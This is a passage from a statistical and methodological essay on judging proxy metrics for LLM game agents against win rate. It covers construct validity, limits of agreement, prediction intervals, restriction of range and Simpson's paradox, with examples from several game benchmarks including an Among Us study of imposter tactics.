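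There is good evidence that a broad common strength underlies scores on different benchmarks. Several groups have applied factor analysis to benchmark scores, looking for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks and found three factors, the first of which accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Both studies took their scores from the same leaderboard company, Artificial Analysis, so they aren't fully independent.

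Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a different collection of scores and a related method, and its first component captured about half the variance. Games contribute to that component about as much as exams do, with a weight of 0.27 for BALROG, a benchmark of six games, and 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A second, much weaker component separates out models that are good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. One of the author's colleagues immediately recognised this as the profile of Anthropic's Claude models.

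Some of the common strength is progress over time. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of date from every benchmark lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval around this drop includes zero. Epoch AI, which finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, warns that benchmarks covering a wide span of release dates tend to correlate more highly, because models released years apart rank the same way on nearly anything. A game study that tests both old and new models will therefore tend to find a higher correlation, whatever its metric measures.

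The forfeit rule accounts for much of the −0.95 correlation between over-budget rate and win rate, and general capability could easily explain the rest. General capability alone would be an awkward explanation, because both measures would have to correlate with it at about 0.97 in absolute value, which is higher than the correlation between most pairs of real benchmarks.

### Holding general capability constant

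The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which asks whether the metric and win rate are still related among models of equal general capability. With *m* for the metric, *w* for win rate and *g* for a score on some general leaderboard,

$$r_{mw \cdot g} = \frac{r_{mw} - r_{mg}\,r_{wg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mg}^2)(1-r_{wg}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation that general capability alone would produce. In the example above, it is 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, as it should be.

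AdvGameBench allows a rough test of this. Four of its twelve models (o3-mini, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash) are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and they have the four highest win rates. Scoring each model 1 if it is a reasoning model and 0 otherwise gives a crude measure of general strength. This score contains no information about the games, and it correlates with win rate at +0.80.

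| Metric | *r* with win rate | Partial *r*, holding model type constant |
|---|---|---|
| Over-correction risk | −0.63 | −0.06 |
| Correction success | +0.96 | +0.93 |

After controlling for general strength, the link between frequent revision and losing almost disappears, but the link between correction success and winning remains. The remaining link is no evidence of skill at correcting, because correction success and winning overlap by definition, and controlling for general strength doesn't remove that overlap.

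The −0.06 is fragile, though, since leaving out Qwen-Max changes it to −0.47. The partial correlation may also subtract part of the effect that the metric is supposed to detect, because training a model to reason may help it win by stopping it from making needless revisions.

Partial correlations are weak evidence in small studies because the formula divides one small number by another. If the metric and win rate both correlate with general capability at 0.9, the denominator is 0.19, so any error in the numerator grows about fivefold. An observed correlation of 0.85 between the metric and win rate then gives a partial correlation of 0.21, and 0.90 gives 0.47. A study of ten models can't reliably distinguish 0.85 from 0.90. Even a partial correlation of 0.47 would have a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.87, and it would have to reach 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level.

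A bigger sample doesn't solve the other problem, which is that no leaderboard measures general capability perfectly. Suppose that the metric, win rate and the leaderboard all correlate with general capability at 0.9 and have nothing else in common. All three correlations between them are then 0.81, and the partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.81 - 0.81^2}{1 - 0.81^2} = 0.45$$

Nothing specific to planning connects the metric to winning in this example. The 0.45 is general capability that the leaderboard failed to capture.

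### GENSTRAT's control

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) has the best control of this sort for a game benchmark. The researchers wrote a program that generates new two-player card games with betting and hidden cards, and had twelve models play 50 of these games in over 40,000 matches. Each model's score is the chips it wins per game, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. GENSTRAT is a leaderboard and not a proxy metric, but the same question applies to it, because a ranking meant to measure strategic reasoning might only reflect general ability.

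To find out, they built new games of other kinds, including card games, a board game with hidden territory, a market and a negotiation. They compared two predictors of strength on these games: their own leaderboard and LMArena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer. They fixed the analysis before looking up any LMArena score. The analysis covered the ten models that played the new games and the three games all ten had finished by then. They later repeated it with all six games.

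| Rank correlation with strength on new games | Three games (planned test) | Six games (later check) |
|---|---|---|
| GENSTRAT leaderboard | +0.99 | +0.95 |
| LMArena | +0.68 | +0.72 |
| GENSTRAT leaderboard, holding LMArena constant | +0.98 (0.76 to 1.00) | +0.90 (0.34 to 1.00) |

The lower end of the interval falls from 0.76 to 0.34 when three games are added, which shows that a partial correlation estimated from ten models is imprecise even when the estimate is close to 1.

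Most of LMArena's agreement with the games comes from separating the five strong models from the five weak ones. LMArena ranks the strong five in nearly the reverse of their order on the three new games (a correlation of −0.90, calculated from the published scores), while the GENSTRAT leaderboard ranks them in the same order as the games. With six games, the GENSTRAT leaderboard's correlation within this group drops to +0.70. Five models are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the GENSTRAT leaderboard adds information about differences among strong models, where a general ranking is least useful.

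It is less clear that the games measure strategic reasoning specifically. Suppose that one general capability almost completely determines the results on both the old and the new games, so that the two sets of results correlate at 0.99, and that LMArena correlates with this capability at only 0.7. The partial correlation controlling for LMArena would then be (0.99 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.98, which is what Shadarevian and colleagues found. A correlation of 0.7 is plausible for LMArena, since Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. A harder test would control for a broader measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale.

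A proxy metric meant to measure planning should predict results in planning-heavy games better than a general leaderboard does, and the games used for this test should have played no part in designing the metric. If a public leaderboard correlates with win rate at 0.85 and the new metric correlates at 0.80, the metric may still help a developer find faults, but its correlation doesn't justify calling it a measure of planning. The comparison takes little extra work because the leaderboard scores are already published.

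General scores predict so well that it is hard for a metric of a specific ability to improve on them. Zhu tried to predict each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other eleven. With linear models, a simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. With decision trees, which fitted worse, the simple average predicted better than the factors. A metric for a specific ability can only add to the prediction by explaining variation that the average doesn't, and some of that variation is noise.

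### What psychologists ask of a test

Psychologists face the same problem because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) separates two uses of a correlation. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The coefficient and a description of the study are enough to support the claim that the test predicts sweating. But a researcher who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety must also consider other explanations. The test might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat at the news of failure.

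Cronbach and Meehl call the postulated attribute a construct, and whether a test measures it is a question of construct validity, which a single coefficient is not enough to answer. In their example, the interpretation that the test measures anxiety is supported because scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with another anxiety scale (0.68), and because patients with anxiety disorders score highest. Scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which is evidence against the interpretation that the test measures ambition.

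They also point out that a correlation can be too high. A question in an intelligence test should become easier with age, but one that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren "would surely be suspect", because it would measure little besides age. A planning metric that correlates at 0.95 with winning is suspect for the same reason. If planning is only one of several things that win games, a good measure of it should sometimes rank agents differently than win rate does.

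A planning metric could in principle replace win rate as the standard, as thermometers replaced people's sense of hot and cold. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with that sense, and later preferred them because they gave more consistent results. But thermometers became the standard by fitting a whole body of physical laws, and no planning metric for game agents has comparable support.

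*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned these ideas into a procedure. A measure needs convergent evidence, which is agreement with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant evidence, which is weaker agreement with measures of different traits. The paper's classic example of failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The test failed because its correlations with mental alertness were too high, leaving no sign of a separate social intelligence.

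Every score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. In a study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The numbers mostly reflected who did the rating. To detect this, researchers have to measure at least two traits by at least two methods, and check whether the same trait measured in different ways correlates more highly than different traits measured in the same way.

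For a game agent, the method includes the game, the harness and the log that the metric comes from. If researchers compute a planning metric and an opponent-modelling metric in each of two games, the planning metric from the first game should correlate more highly with the planning metric from the second than with the opponent-modelling metric from the first. Yuan and colleagues use three games but average over them, so readers can't tell from their main table whether a model that overspends in tower defence also overspends in the card game. GENSTRAT has a milder form of the same weakness. Its new games run on the same engine as the old ones, with the same kind of rulebooks and scoring, while LMArena differs in both trait and method. Some of the gap between +0.99 and +0.68 may come from a shared format that suits some models.

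Language-model researchers have started to apply these standards to benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, of which 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity, according to Zhu. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) treats convergent and discriminant correlations as the core of construct validity and tests them with factor models. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tests on one large leaderboard was 0.64 and fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part that model size predicts, which leaves more room for the tests to measure separate abilities.

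Zhu proposes two tests for claims that a new benchmark measures something distinct. The structural test removes the effect of release date and checks whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. The predictive test checks whether several factors predict the benchmark better than one average does. The four benchmarks of professional work failed the first test and passed the second, so the conclusion can depend on which test is used. Designers of game metrics could run both tests, but twelve models would be too few, since Zhu described even 96 configurations as a small sample for the structural test.

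### Validity as a causal claim

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. They object to the focus on correlations, which may be evidence of validity but are not the same as validity. A barometer reading correlates with tomorrow's rain, but rain doesn't cause the reading, so a barometer doesn't measure rain.

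Under this definition, a metric can predict win rate very well without being a valid measure of planning, if something other than planning affects both the metric and the win rate. A weak correlation with win rate doesn't show that a planning metric is invalid, because planning may cause the metric's values but matter little in that particular game. It does make the metric less useful to anyone who cares about winning.

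Language models may not meet the requirement that the attribute exists. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds: a "deep" one, where a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a "contingent" one, where many separate abilities rise together only because developers work on all of them. If we live in the deep world, there may be no separate planning ability to measure, and every planning metric is a noisy measure of general capability. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as some evidence for the contingent world, though not very strong evidence, because Anthropic focused on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics.

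The causal definition can be tested even though nobody can observe planning directly, because researchers can intervene on a language model in ways they can't on a person. Such experiments can separate explanations that predict the same correlation. For example, researchers could give the agent a tool that totals the price of its plan and change nothing else. If overspending then disappears, the over-budget rate was mostly measuring arithmetic. If the agent keeps overspending even when it has the correct total, poor arithmetic doesn't explain the overspending.

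### Forecasting, responding and winning

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, ran experiments of this kind on opponent modelling. Their game is 50 rounds of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each round, both players choose a place. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider gets the opposite. The opponents are programs, some of which predict the model's next choice. Because Xie and colleagues know each program's predictions and its exact chance of choosing either place, they can score three steps separately: forecasting the opponent, choosing the best response to the forecast, and winning points.

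A seeker's choice can be right even when the forecast behind it is poor. If the opponent will choose the first place with probability 0.9, a seeker who forecasts 0.51 and a seeker who forecasts 0.90 both go there and earn the same points, though only the second understands the opponent. Conversely, if the true probability is 0.52, a forecast of 0.48 is almost perfect but leads to the wrong choice.

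The results also show that a model can learn to play better without learning to forecast well. Xie and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves, and its average score as seeker against one of the more sophisticated programs rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match. A second version, which also learned to write out the opponent's strategy and next move, improved in both roles. In a test on six recorded matches, this second version's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, down from 0.168 before training, but always answering 50% would have given an error of 0.052.

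Points can also come from exploiting a simple opponent. Another trained model averaged +38.3 as seeker against a program that repeats a choice after winning and switches after losing, but −8.6 against GPT-5.4. Testing it only against the program would have made it look excellent at opponent modelling.

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as the player with and without access to the opponent's true belief. It chose the best response in 36 of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of that belief, and in 52 of 54 when they gave it the true one. In a separate test on 24 matches, its reports of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess. So the model was much weaker at working out the belief than at using it. A win rate would have combined the two abilities. The experiment is small, and because a simple rule could turn the supplied belief into the right choice, the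 52 correct choices don't show sophisticated reasoning.

A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give accurate probabilities gave answers whose parts agreed with one another over 99% of the time, so the final move followed from the forecast. But its forecasts were worse than a constant guess. A metric of how consistently an agent follows its own analysis would have given this model a nearly perfect score despite its poor forecasts.

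Shadarevian and colleagues found a similar gap in their card games. They had a language model rate the reasoning behind 9,778 moves for planning depth, use of private information and attention to the opponent. Deeper planning correlated with larger winnings in the games where later events matter most, and so did reasoning about one's own cards in the games where those cards matter most. Reasoning about the opponent didn't correlate with winnings, even in the games that depend most on who the opponent is. Yet when models were told the opponent's exact strategy, their winnings rose by 0.72 chips per game, so this knowledge was valuable but the models' reasoning didn't supply it. They had little to learn from, because each match was a single deal with no memory of earlier ones.

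Win rate is a poor criterion for a metric of opponent modelling in games like these. A valid metric could fail to correlate with win rate because modelling the opponent rarely decides the result, and a metric that only tracks general strength could still correlate with it. With the opponents in Xie and colleagues' study, researchers can check the metric more directly by comparing it with the accuracy of the agent's forecasts. Xie and colleagues suggest going further, with games in which an agent that tracks beliefs would act differently from one that only reacts to recent moves.

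## Correlation, agreement and prediction

The fourth premise is that the metric can replace win rate. It can do so without measuring planning, as long as it shows which agents win. A high *r* shows only that the metric and win rate rise and fall together across the models tested. Their values may still be very different, and a prediction for a new model may still be far off. Researchers nevertheless often treat a high correlation as proof that the metric shows which agents win.

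### A metric that is always half the win rate

If a metric always equals half the win rate, an agent that wins 80% of its games scores 40 and one that wins 50% scores 25. The points lie exactly on a straight line, so *r* = 1, although the metric is 40 points too low for the first agent. Adding ten points to every score would still leave *r* at 1. Pearson's formula subtracts each measure's average and divides by its spread, which removes any difference in offset or scale.

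Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, give a medical version of this example. Skinfold calipers measure a double layer of fat, so their readings correlate perfectly with readings divided by two, but nobody could mix the two in one set of records. Bland and Altman wanted to know when doctors can replace one instrument with another. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one, and the readings correlated at 0.94. Then they took the difference between the two readings for each person and calculated the average difference $\bar{d}$ and its standard deviation *s*. If the differences are bell-shaped, about 95% of them lie between the limits of agreement:

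$$\bar{d} - 2s \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{d} + 2s$$

The average difference was only −2.1 litres per minute, but the standard deviation was 38.8, so the limits were −79.7 and +75.5. Bland and Altman considered this unacceptable for clinical use. Two devices for measuring blood oxygen had limits of −2.0 and +2.8 percentage points, which was close enough that either device could be used. The tolerable difference depends on the use, and Bland and Altman recommend deciding it in advance.

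In AdvGameBench, correction success and win rate are both percentages and correlate at +0.96. Correction success is 1.8 points lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6.1, so the limits of agreement are −14.0 and +10.5. Reading a model's correction success as its win rate could therefore produce an error larger than the gap between first place and fourth. With only twelve models, each limit is uncertain by about seven points in either direction.

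Some of this disagreement is noise. Bland and Altman took a second reading from each person and found that the small meter's two readings often differed. Likewise, o3-mini's correction success is based on only about 14 revisions, so its standard error is about 11 points.

Limits of agreement make sense only for measures that have the same units and are supposed to give the same value. Actions per minute and win rate have different units, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. The over-budget rate is a percentage, as win rate is, but there is no reason to expect a model that goes over budget in 45% of its turns to win 45% of its games. In game research, limits of agreement would be useful for comparing win rates from a short tournament with win rates from a long one. Other metrics need to be converted into win rates first. For example, doubling the half-win-rate metric converts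 it and removes the disagreement.

Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, combines correlation and agreement in one number, which reaches 1 only if every point lies on the line where the two measures are equal. VSNi, the company behind the statistics program Genstat, writes it as *r* times a penalty for differences in scale and offset:

$$\rho_c = r \times \frac{2}{v + 1/v + u^2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad u = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1 s_2}}$$

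where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two averages and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the two standard deviations. With AdvGameBench's win rates, the half-win-rate metric has an *r* of 1 but a concordance of about 0.27. Correction success has a concordance of 0.94. On a scale that MedCalc, another statistics program, quotes in its manual, that counts as "moderate" agreement. The limits of agreement are more informative, because they are in percentage points and a reader can judge whether an error of 14 points matters.

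### The error that remains at high *r*

The usual way to convert a metric into win rates is to fit a straight line through the models tested. The points scatter around the line, and the standard deviation of this scatter, as a share of the standard deviation of win rates, is

$$\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

At *r* = 0.9, the typical error in predicting win rate from the metric is still 44% of what it would be if one guessed the average win rate for every model.

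A prediction for a new model is a little less certain than this, because the line comes from a limited number of models. For a model with an average score on the metric, the 95% prediction interval is

$$\hat{y} \pm t \, s_y \sqrt{\frac{(1-r^2)(n-1)}{n-2}} \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted win rate, $s_y$ is the standard deviation of the win rates and *t* is 2.23 for twelve models. AdvGameBench's win rates have a standard deviation of about 16.5 points. At *r* = 0.95 the margin is therefore 2.23 × 16.5 × 0.327 × 1.04, or about 12.5 points.

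| *r* | Remaining scatter (share of the spread in win rate) | Random pairs in the right order | 95% interval for a new average model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71% | 75% | ±28.6 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 80% | ±24.1 |
| 0.90 | 44% | 86% | ±17.5 |
| 0.95 | 31% | 90% | ±12.5 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 95% | ±5.7 |

With a correlation as strong as the one Yuan and colleagues report for the over-budget rate, a new model with an average score would have a predicted win rate of 52%, ±12.5 points. That range covers fourth to ninth place in the AdvGameBench table. For a model whose score is two standard deviations from the average, the interval widens to about ±14.5 points. The metric is still useful, because the interval would be about ±38 points without it.

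These intervals assume that the new model follows the same line as the old ones. The over-budget rate also can't go below zero, which the two o3 models have already reached, so every later model that never overspends would get the same predicted win rate, however well it plays. If most new models learn to add up prices correctly, the metric will stop distinguishing between them.

### Why close rivals fare worse

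Most readers of a leaderboard want to know which of two agents is better. Suppose that the metric and win rate follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that both are bell-shaped and the points scatter evenly around a straight line. The metric then puts a random pair of agents in the right order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

with the arcsine in radians. This gives 86% at *r* = 0.9 and 90% at 0.95, where tossing a coin would give 50%. But a random pair usually contains two agents of quite different strength. If the two win rates are *d* points apart and win rates have a standard deviation of *s*, the probability is

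$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,d}{s\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. With AdvGameBench's spread of 16.5 points:

| Gap in win rate | *r* = 0.90 | *r* = 0.95 | *r* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| 5 points | 67% | 74% | 93% |
| 10 points | 81% | 90% | over 99% |
| 20 points | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

At *r* = 0.95, a metric ranks two agents that are two points apart only slightly better than a coin toss would. Correction success similarly has trouble with close pairs in the real data. It orders 63 of the 66 pairs of models correctly, and all three mistakes are among the twelve pairs less than seven points apart.

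*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes reporting the smallest gap between two models at which a proxy test picks the better one at least 80% of the time. By the formula above, that gap is about 6.5 points for a metric with *r* = 0.95 in AdvGameBench. The paper studies micro-benchmarks, which replace thousands of test questions with a few well-chosen ones. On two different benchmarks, ten questions chosen by the same method gave rank correlations with the full test of 0.73 and 0.43, but the smallest reliable gap was six points for both. Judged by correlation alone, one micro-benchmark would have seemed much better than the other at telling models apart.

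They also compared 32 models of the same size, which is closer to how developers use such tests. With 25 questions, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect was at least five points, and 51% of the pairs were no more than five points apart. So the 25-question test couldn't reliably identify the better model in about half of the comparisons.

Pairwise accuracy, which WMT adopted in 2021, is easier to interpret than *r* because it describes the decision that readers make. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi et al., 2021) argued for it on these grounds in machine translation, where a company has to decide whether a new system is better than its current one. The best metric it tested, COMET, agreed with human judges on 83.4% of 3,344 pairs of systems. Counting only the pairs in which the judges' preference was statistically significant raised COMET's accuracy to 96.5% and that of BLEU, an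 older metric, from 74.6% to 88.2%.

Kocmi and colleagues also preferred pairwise accuracy because some metrics use different ranges of values for different languages, which would make a correlation across all the pairs misleading. Games have the same problem, since a ten-point gap in one game may mean something quite different in another. Pairwise accuracy lets researchers combine results from several games without putting them on a common scale. However, researchers should report it separately for close and distant pairs, because the overall figure depends on how many easy pairs the study includes.

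### Restriction of range

A correlation shrinks when a study covers only models of similar strength, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. The metric may be just as accurate for those models, as Bland and Altman's breathing data show. The correlation between two breathing meters was 0.94 for everyone, 0.88 for people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for people above it. Bland and Altman write that it would be "absurd" to conclude that the meters agree less well within each group than overall. The errors are similar, but people within each group differ less, so the errors make up a larger share of the variation.

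A correlation of 0.95 across a field with a standard deviation of 16.5 points shrinks, by the earlier formula for selected models, to 0.68 among leading models with a standard deviation of 5 points, and to 0.42 if their standard deviation is 2.5 points. With only a handful of models, the measured correlation can easily be zero or negative even when the true correlation is 0.42.

This has happened in machine translation. According to Mathur and colleagues, the organisers of the 2019 WMT contest recalculated the metrics' correlations for only the best systems. The correlations fell in seven of 18 language pairs, and tended towards zero or below when only the top four systems were left. But correlations among four neighbouring systems are erratic at every level of quality, so Mathur and colleagues concluded that there were too few systems to tell whether the metrics did worse on high-quality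 translations, as the results had suggested.

The AdvGameBench results are unstable in the same way. Correction success correlates with win rate at +0.94 among the top four models, but at only +0.14 among the models in fourth to seventh place. The two groups have almost the same range of win rates and share one model (Gemini-2.5-Flash), so the difference is probably due to chance. Neither figure reliably estimates how well the metric works among similar models.

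A low correlation among the leaders is therefore weak evidence that a metric has stopped working. But it does mean the metric isn't accurate enough to rank them, even if the correlation across the whole field is high. Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by reporting the typical error in percentage points, because this depends less on which models they include.

### Testing the prediction on held-out models

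The most direct way to test how well a metric predicts win rate is to leave out one model, fit the line to the others, predict the missing win rate and record the error, then repeat this for every model. For correction success in AdvGameBench, the average error is 4.2 percentage points. Guessing the average win rate of the other eleven models gives an average error of 14.5 points, so the metric improves the predictions. The largest error is for Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which has a predicted win rate of 62.0% and an actual win rate of 52.5%.

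Leaving out one model at a time may be too easy a test, because another model from the same company stays in the data. Leaving out one company at a time makes little difference here, with an average error of 3.9 points. A more basic weakness is that correction success comes from the same games as win rate, so anyone who has played enough games to measure it already has a win rate. A metric would save money only if it predicted win rate well from fewer or shorter games, and the held-out test should use only the games that a future user would play.

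Later models are also a harder test than models from the same period. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) ran such a test using a table of scores for 84 models on 133 ordinary benchmarks. For each of 27 models, they fitted their method only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures somewhat understate the prediction error because they count the revealed scores as predictions with no error.

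In a separate test with hidden scores, their method correctly ordered 83.8% of all model pairs, and 92.1% of the pairs whose scores were at least five points apart. They also attach a 90% prediction interval to each score, so a user can see when it would be safer to run the benchmark. A game researcher could do the same with a proxy metric.

A held-out test fails if information about the held-out model leaks in. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from the scores of similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points without the real names of the models and benchmarks and 3.5 with them. Memorized published results may explain the lower error. A less obvious leak occurs when researchers use all the models to choose the best of many metrics and only then hold some out. The held-out models have already influenced the choice of metric, so the error will look too small.

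### Sorting a wide field into tiers

A high correlation justifies using a metric to sort a wide field of agents into rough tiers. Under the bivariate normal model with *r* = 0.9, about 80% of the agents in the top third by win rate are also in the top third by the metric, and fewer than 1% are in the bottom third. A developer with fifty versions of an agent could therefore discard the bottom third by the metric with little risk of losing one of the best, and run full tournaments only among the rest.

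If the best agent is well ahead, it may also be easier to identify than the order of the agents in the middle. Among the 32 similar models that Yauney and colleagues compared, two-thirds of the top model's comparisons showed a gap larger than the smallest reliable one, but only one-third of a middling model's did. When several leading agents are within a few points of one another, the metric can narrow the field to them, but choosing among them still requires playing games.

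## Differences between models and the effect of changing one

A metric that predicts which models win is useful to someone choosing a model. But a developer usually has a model already, and wants to know whether it would win more if it overspent less or issued more valid commands. The claim that a metric "goes with winning" could be an answer to any of these questions:

- Do models with a higher score on the metric win more?
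- Does a given model win more in the games where its score is higher?
- If someone changes an agent so that its score rises, does it win more?

A correlation across models answers only the first, and the answers can have opposite signs.

### Opposite signs in the same games

Suppose three models each play 100 games of a strategy game, and the metric is the number of scouts a model sends out. Each model sends two more scouts in half of its games than in the other half.

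| Model | Games with fewer scouts | Games with more scouts | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 scout, 40% won | 3 scouts, 20% won | 2 scouts, 30% won |
| B | 3 scouts, 60% won | 5 scouts, 40% won | 4 scouts, 50% won |
| C | 5 scouts, 80% won | 7 scouts, 60% won | 6 scouts, 70% won |

Across the three models, scouting and win rate have a correlation of +1. Within each model, the correlation between scouting and winning is about −0.2, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. This could easily happen if better models scout more overall but every model sends extra scouts when it has lost track of the enemy army, which is usually a bad sign.

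A researcher might also put all 300 games into one calculation. Because each model played the same number of games, the covariance (the average product of the two distances from the average) then splits into two parts:

$$\text{cov}_{\text{all games}} = \text{average cov}_{\text{within models}} + \text{cov}_{\text{between model averages}}$$

Here it is −0.10 + 0.27 = +0.17, and the pooled correlation also happens to be +0.17. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. The pooled correlation depends on which models the researcher tested. It would have been negative with three models that scouted about equally often.

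The developers of Model B can't predict from these coefficients what would happen if they changed its prompt to ask for two more scouts. The win rate might stay at 50% if scouting is just a habit of strong models, or it might rise if scouts reveal attacks in time. The negative correlation within each model is consistent with both outcomes, because it comes from games in which the model was already in trouble.

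### Fake missions in Among Us

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, report coefficients of both kinds for the same behaviours. They built a version of the hidden-role game Among Us in Minecraft. Two imposters try to kill six crewmates without being seen, while the crewmates complete small tasks called missions and hold meetings to vote out suspects. The players are vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. A language model judge counted 23 kinds of deception in the game logs, such as an imposter pretending to work on a mission to look innocent.

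The first experiment used two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, with many different harness settings. Over 192 games, the number of fake missions in a game had a correlation of −0.07 with the imposters winning it. The second experiment compared twelve models. Among the three best and three worst imposters, a model's average number of fake missions per game had a correlation of +0.72 with its win rate as imposter. The best three averaged 12.6 fake missions per game, and the worst three averaged 1.9.

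The correlation of +0.72 with win rate is weak evidence by itself. With only six models, its Fisher 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.97, and choosing only the best and worst models inflates a correlation. The result also depends heavily on the two Gemini 3 models, which faked 15 to 18 missions per game. Kimi-K2.5, the second-best imposter, faked only 3.8 and relied more on lies and accusations in meetings.

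Ahn and colleagues warn against directly comparing the signs of the two coefficients, because one uses games as data points and the other uses models. For a fairer comparison, they went back to the 576 games that the six models had played as imposters and computed the correlation game by game, as in the first experiment. For fake missions it was +0.17. If the games are independent, the interval around this is 0.09 to 0.25, and the one around the earlier −0.07 is −0.21 to 0.07, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. For most of the 23 behaviours, the correlation had the same sign in both sets of games, but fake missions were one of two clear exceptions.

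The game-by-game coefficient of +0.17 still pools 576 games from six models that differ greatly in both measures. If no model won any more often in the games where it faked more missions, the coefficient would still be roughly 0.13 to 0.21, estimated from the averages that Ahn and colleagues report. The exact figure depends on how much each model's count of faked missions varies from game to game (a standard deviation of eight missions gives 0.13). So the whole +0.17 could come from differences between the models.

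Counter-accusations, in which an imposter answers suspicion by accusing someone else, are a clearer example of opposite signs. In the same 576 games, models that made more of them won less (−0.52 across the six models), but imposters did slightly better in games with more of them (+0.11). The −0.52 is weak evidence, because its interval runs from −0.94 to 0.50 and the best and worst imposters made nearly the same number, 7.2 and 7.6 per game. But a developer who read only that coefficient might tell an agent to stop accusing people, which the game-by-game figure doesn't support.

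Some behaviours correlate with winning in the same direction in every comparison. The correlation for running away after a kill was +0.41 in the first set of games, +0.37 in the second and +0.59 across the six models. It was also positive within each model, which is the correlation to use when testing whether a given model wins more in games where it runs away after kills more often. However, there is some criterion contamination, because an imposter can run away after a kill only if it has killed somebody, and the imposters win once the surviving crewmates no longer outnumber them.

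### Short and long chess games

A pooled coefficient can mix together more than just models. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 real chess games and asked it to write down the resulting position. They cut the games to between 5 and 50 moves, with 2,000 games in each length group.

Each answer received two scores. Edit distance counts how many characters of the answer would have to change to make it correct. State precision measures how many random four-move sequences that are legal in the position GPT-4o gave would also be legal in the true one. Edit distance can be misleading, because leaving out a king changes very few characters but makes the position meaningless.

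Over all 10,000 games, the two scores had a Kendall coefficient of 0.69 (with edit distance reversed, so that higher is better on both). Within groups of games of equal length, the coefficient fell as the games got longer, until the scores were almost unrelated. GPT-4o tracks the board less accurately in longer games. Its average state precision dropped from about 0.6 in the shortest group to 0.015 in the longest, so both scores are high for short games and low for long ones. Kendall's coefficient compares pairs of games, and with five groups of equal size, 80% of the pairs contain games of different lengths. In most of those pairs, both scores rank the games in the same order because one game is longer.

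Part of the drop in correlation within groups may be a floor effect, since scores differ little when nearly every answer is bad. Neither score is a win rate, and there was only one model, so the study doesn't test whether tracking the board helps an agent win. It does give a good reason to be careful when games vary in difficulty. If a benchmark has easy and hard opponents, almost any measure of tidy play will look better against the easy ones, and so will the win rate, which can produce a correlation between the two. Researchers can avoid this by computing the coefficient separately for each opponent or game length and then averaging the results.

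### Surrogates in medicine

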